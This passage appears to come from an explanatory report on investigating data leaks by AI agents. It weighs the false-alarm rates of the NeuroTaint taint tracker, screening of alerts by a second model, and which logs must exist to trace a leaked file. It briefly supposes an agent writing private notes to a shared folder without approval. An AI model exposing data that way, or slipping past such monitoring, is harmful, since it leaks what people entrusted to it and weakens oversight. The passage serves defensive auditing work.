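If 100 out of 100,000 writes were leaks, NeuroTaint would find about 94 of them and raise about 8,000 false alarms. Someone would have to check about 86 alerts for each leak found, even though NeuroTaint's precision on TaintBench was 92%.

The 8% depends heavily on which harmless scenarios the researchers included:

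| Scenarios without a flow | Number | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| the output is on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 |
| the model could have known the content already | 6 | 1 |
| a source and a sink appear, but nothing flows between them | 140 | 1 |
| other harmless scenarios | 40 | 0 |

If only the last two kinds occurred, the false-alarm rate would be 1 in 180, and about 14% of alerts would be real. But an agent that works on Ana's launch all day will write many files on the same topic as `notes.md`, and NeuroTaint flagged every harmless scenario of that kind. This supports AgentTriage's rule that similar text doesn't prove a link, though similarity can still help an investigator decide where to look.

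The real false-alarm rate could also be higher than 8%. *Ghost in the Agent* gives a similarity threshold of 0.60 for ordinary comparisons and 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If the researchers used the stricter threshold only for scenarios they knew to be harmless, NeuroTaint would perform worse in practice than in the test, because a company doesn't know in advance which writes are harmless.

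A second model can screen the alerts. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed all 203, it dismissed the 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. However, its instructions told it to treat test markers as sensitive content, a hint that real documents wouldn't provide. Although no false alarms remained in the 200 scenarios, the test was also too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, only about 6% of the remaining alerts would be real.

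Every real flow also counts as a leak in these figures, even though agents are supposed to use their sources. The report on Atlas is a leak only if someone who can open it isn't allowed to read the forecast. A company could cut the number of alerts by having NeuroTaint find the source and then checking whether everyone who can open the destination is allowed to read the source. If they are, the alert could wait.

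### Which logs must already exist?

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears and puts the text that the model read near the top. If nobody logs that text, it is usually gone once the model has answered. Repeating the query later may not help, because models can give different answers to the same question and the provider may have replaced the model.

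To investigate `summary.md` months later, Ana would need most of these records:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| the full text of each query, with the model's version | whether the notes were in the conversation |
| each tool call and its result, with a shared number | whether the write succeeded |
| file reads and writes from the kernel | what a script opened |
| each saved memory and its sources | whether text came from an earlier session |
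| the folder's members at the time, and who opened the file | who could read it and who did |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends logging rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information, and protecting logs so that tampering is evident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the agent's level of autonomy, both as designed and in practice, to what should be logged. Such a record would show whether Ana approved the write or the agent acted alone.

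The company that runs the agent may not have the necessary records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that companies may be unable to monitor the context that users provide, and that current memory systems may not support an investigation. Full logs also create another store of private data, and removing names doesn't always make it anonymous. As a compromise, the company could delete the full text after a few weeks but keep a list of the files in each conversation, with their hashes. The list couldn't show what the model did with those files, but it could narrow the search.

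The EU's AI Act will make some logs more common. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite Article 12, which requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic event recording, and Article 19, which covers keeping the logs. An agent that summarises project notes may not count as high-risk, so Ana's company might have logs only if it chooses to set them up.

### What Ana can still do

Once Ana finds the leak, she can delete `summary.md` from the shared folder so that nobody else opens it there. She can also search forward through the provenance graph for copies and for agents that have read the file. If the file contained a password, she can change the password. She can't replace a customer's billing history in the same way, or undo the disclosure of a launch date that Chen has already read. If the company audits its logs only at night, Chen may have had the whole day to read the file.
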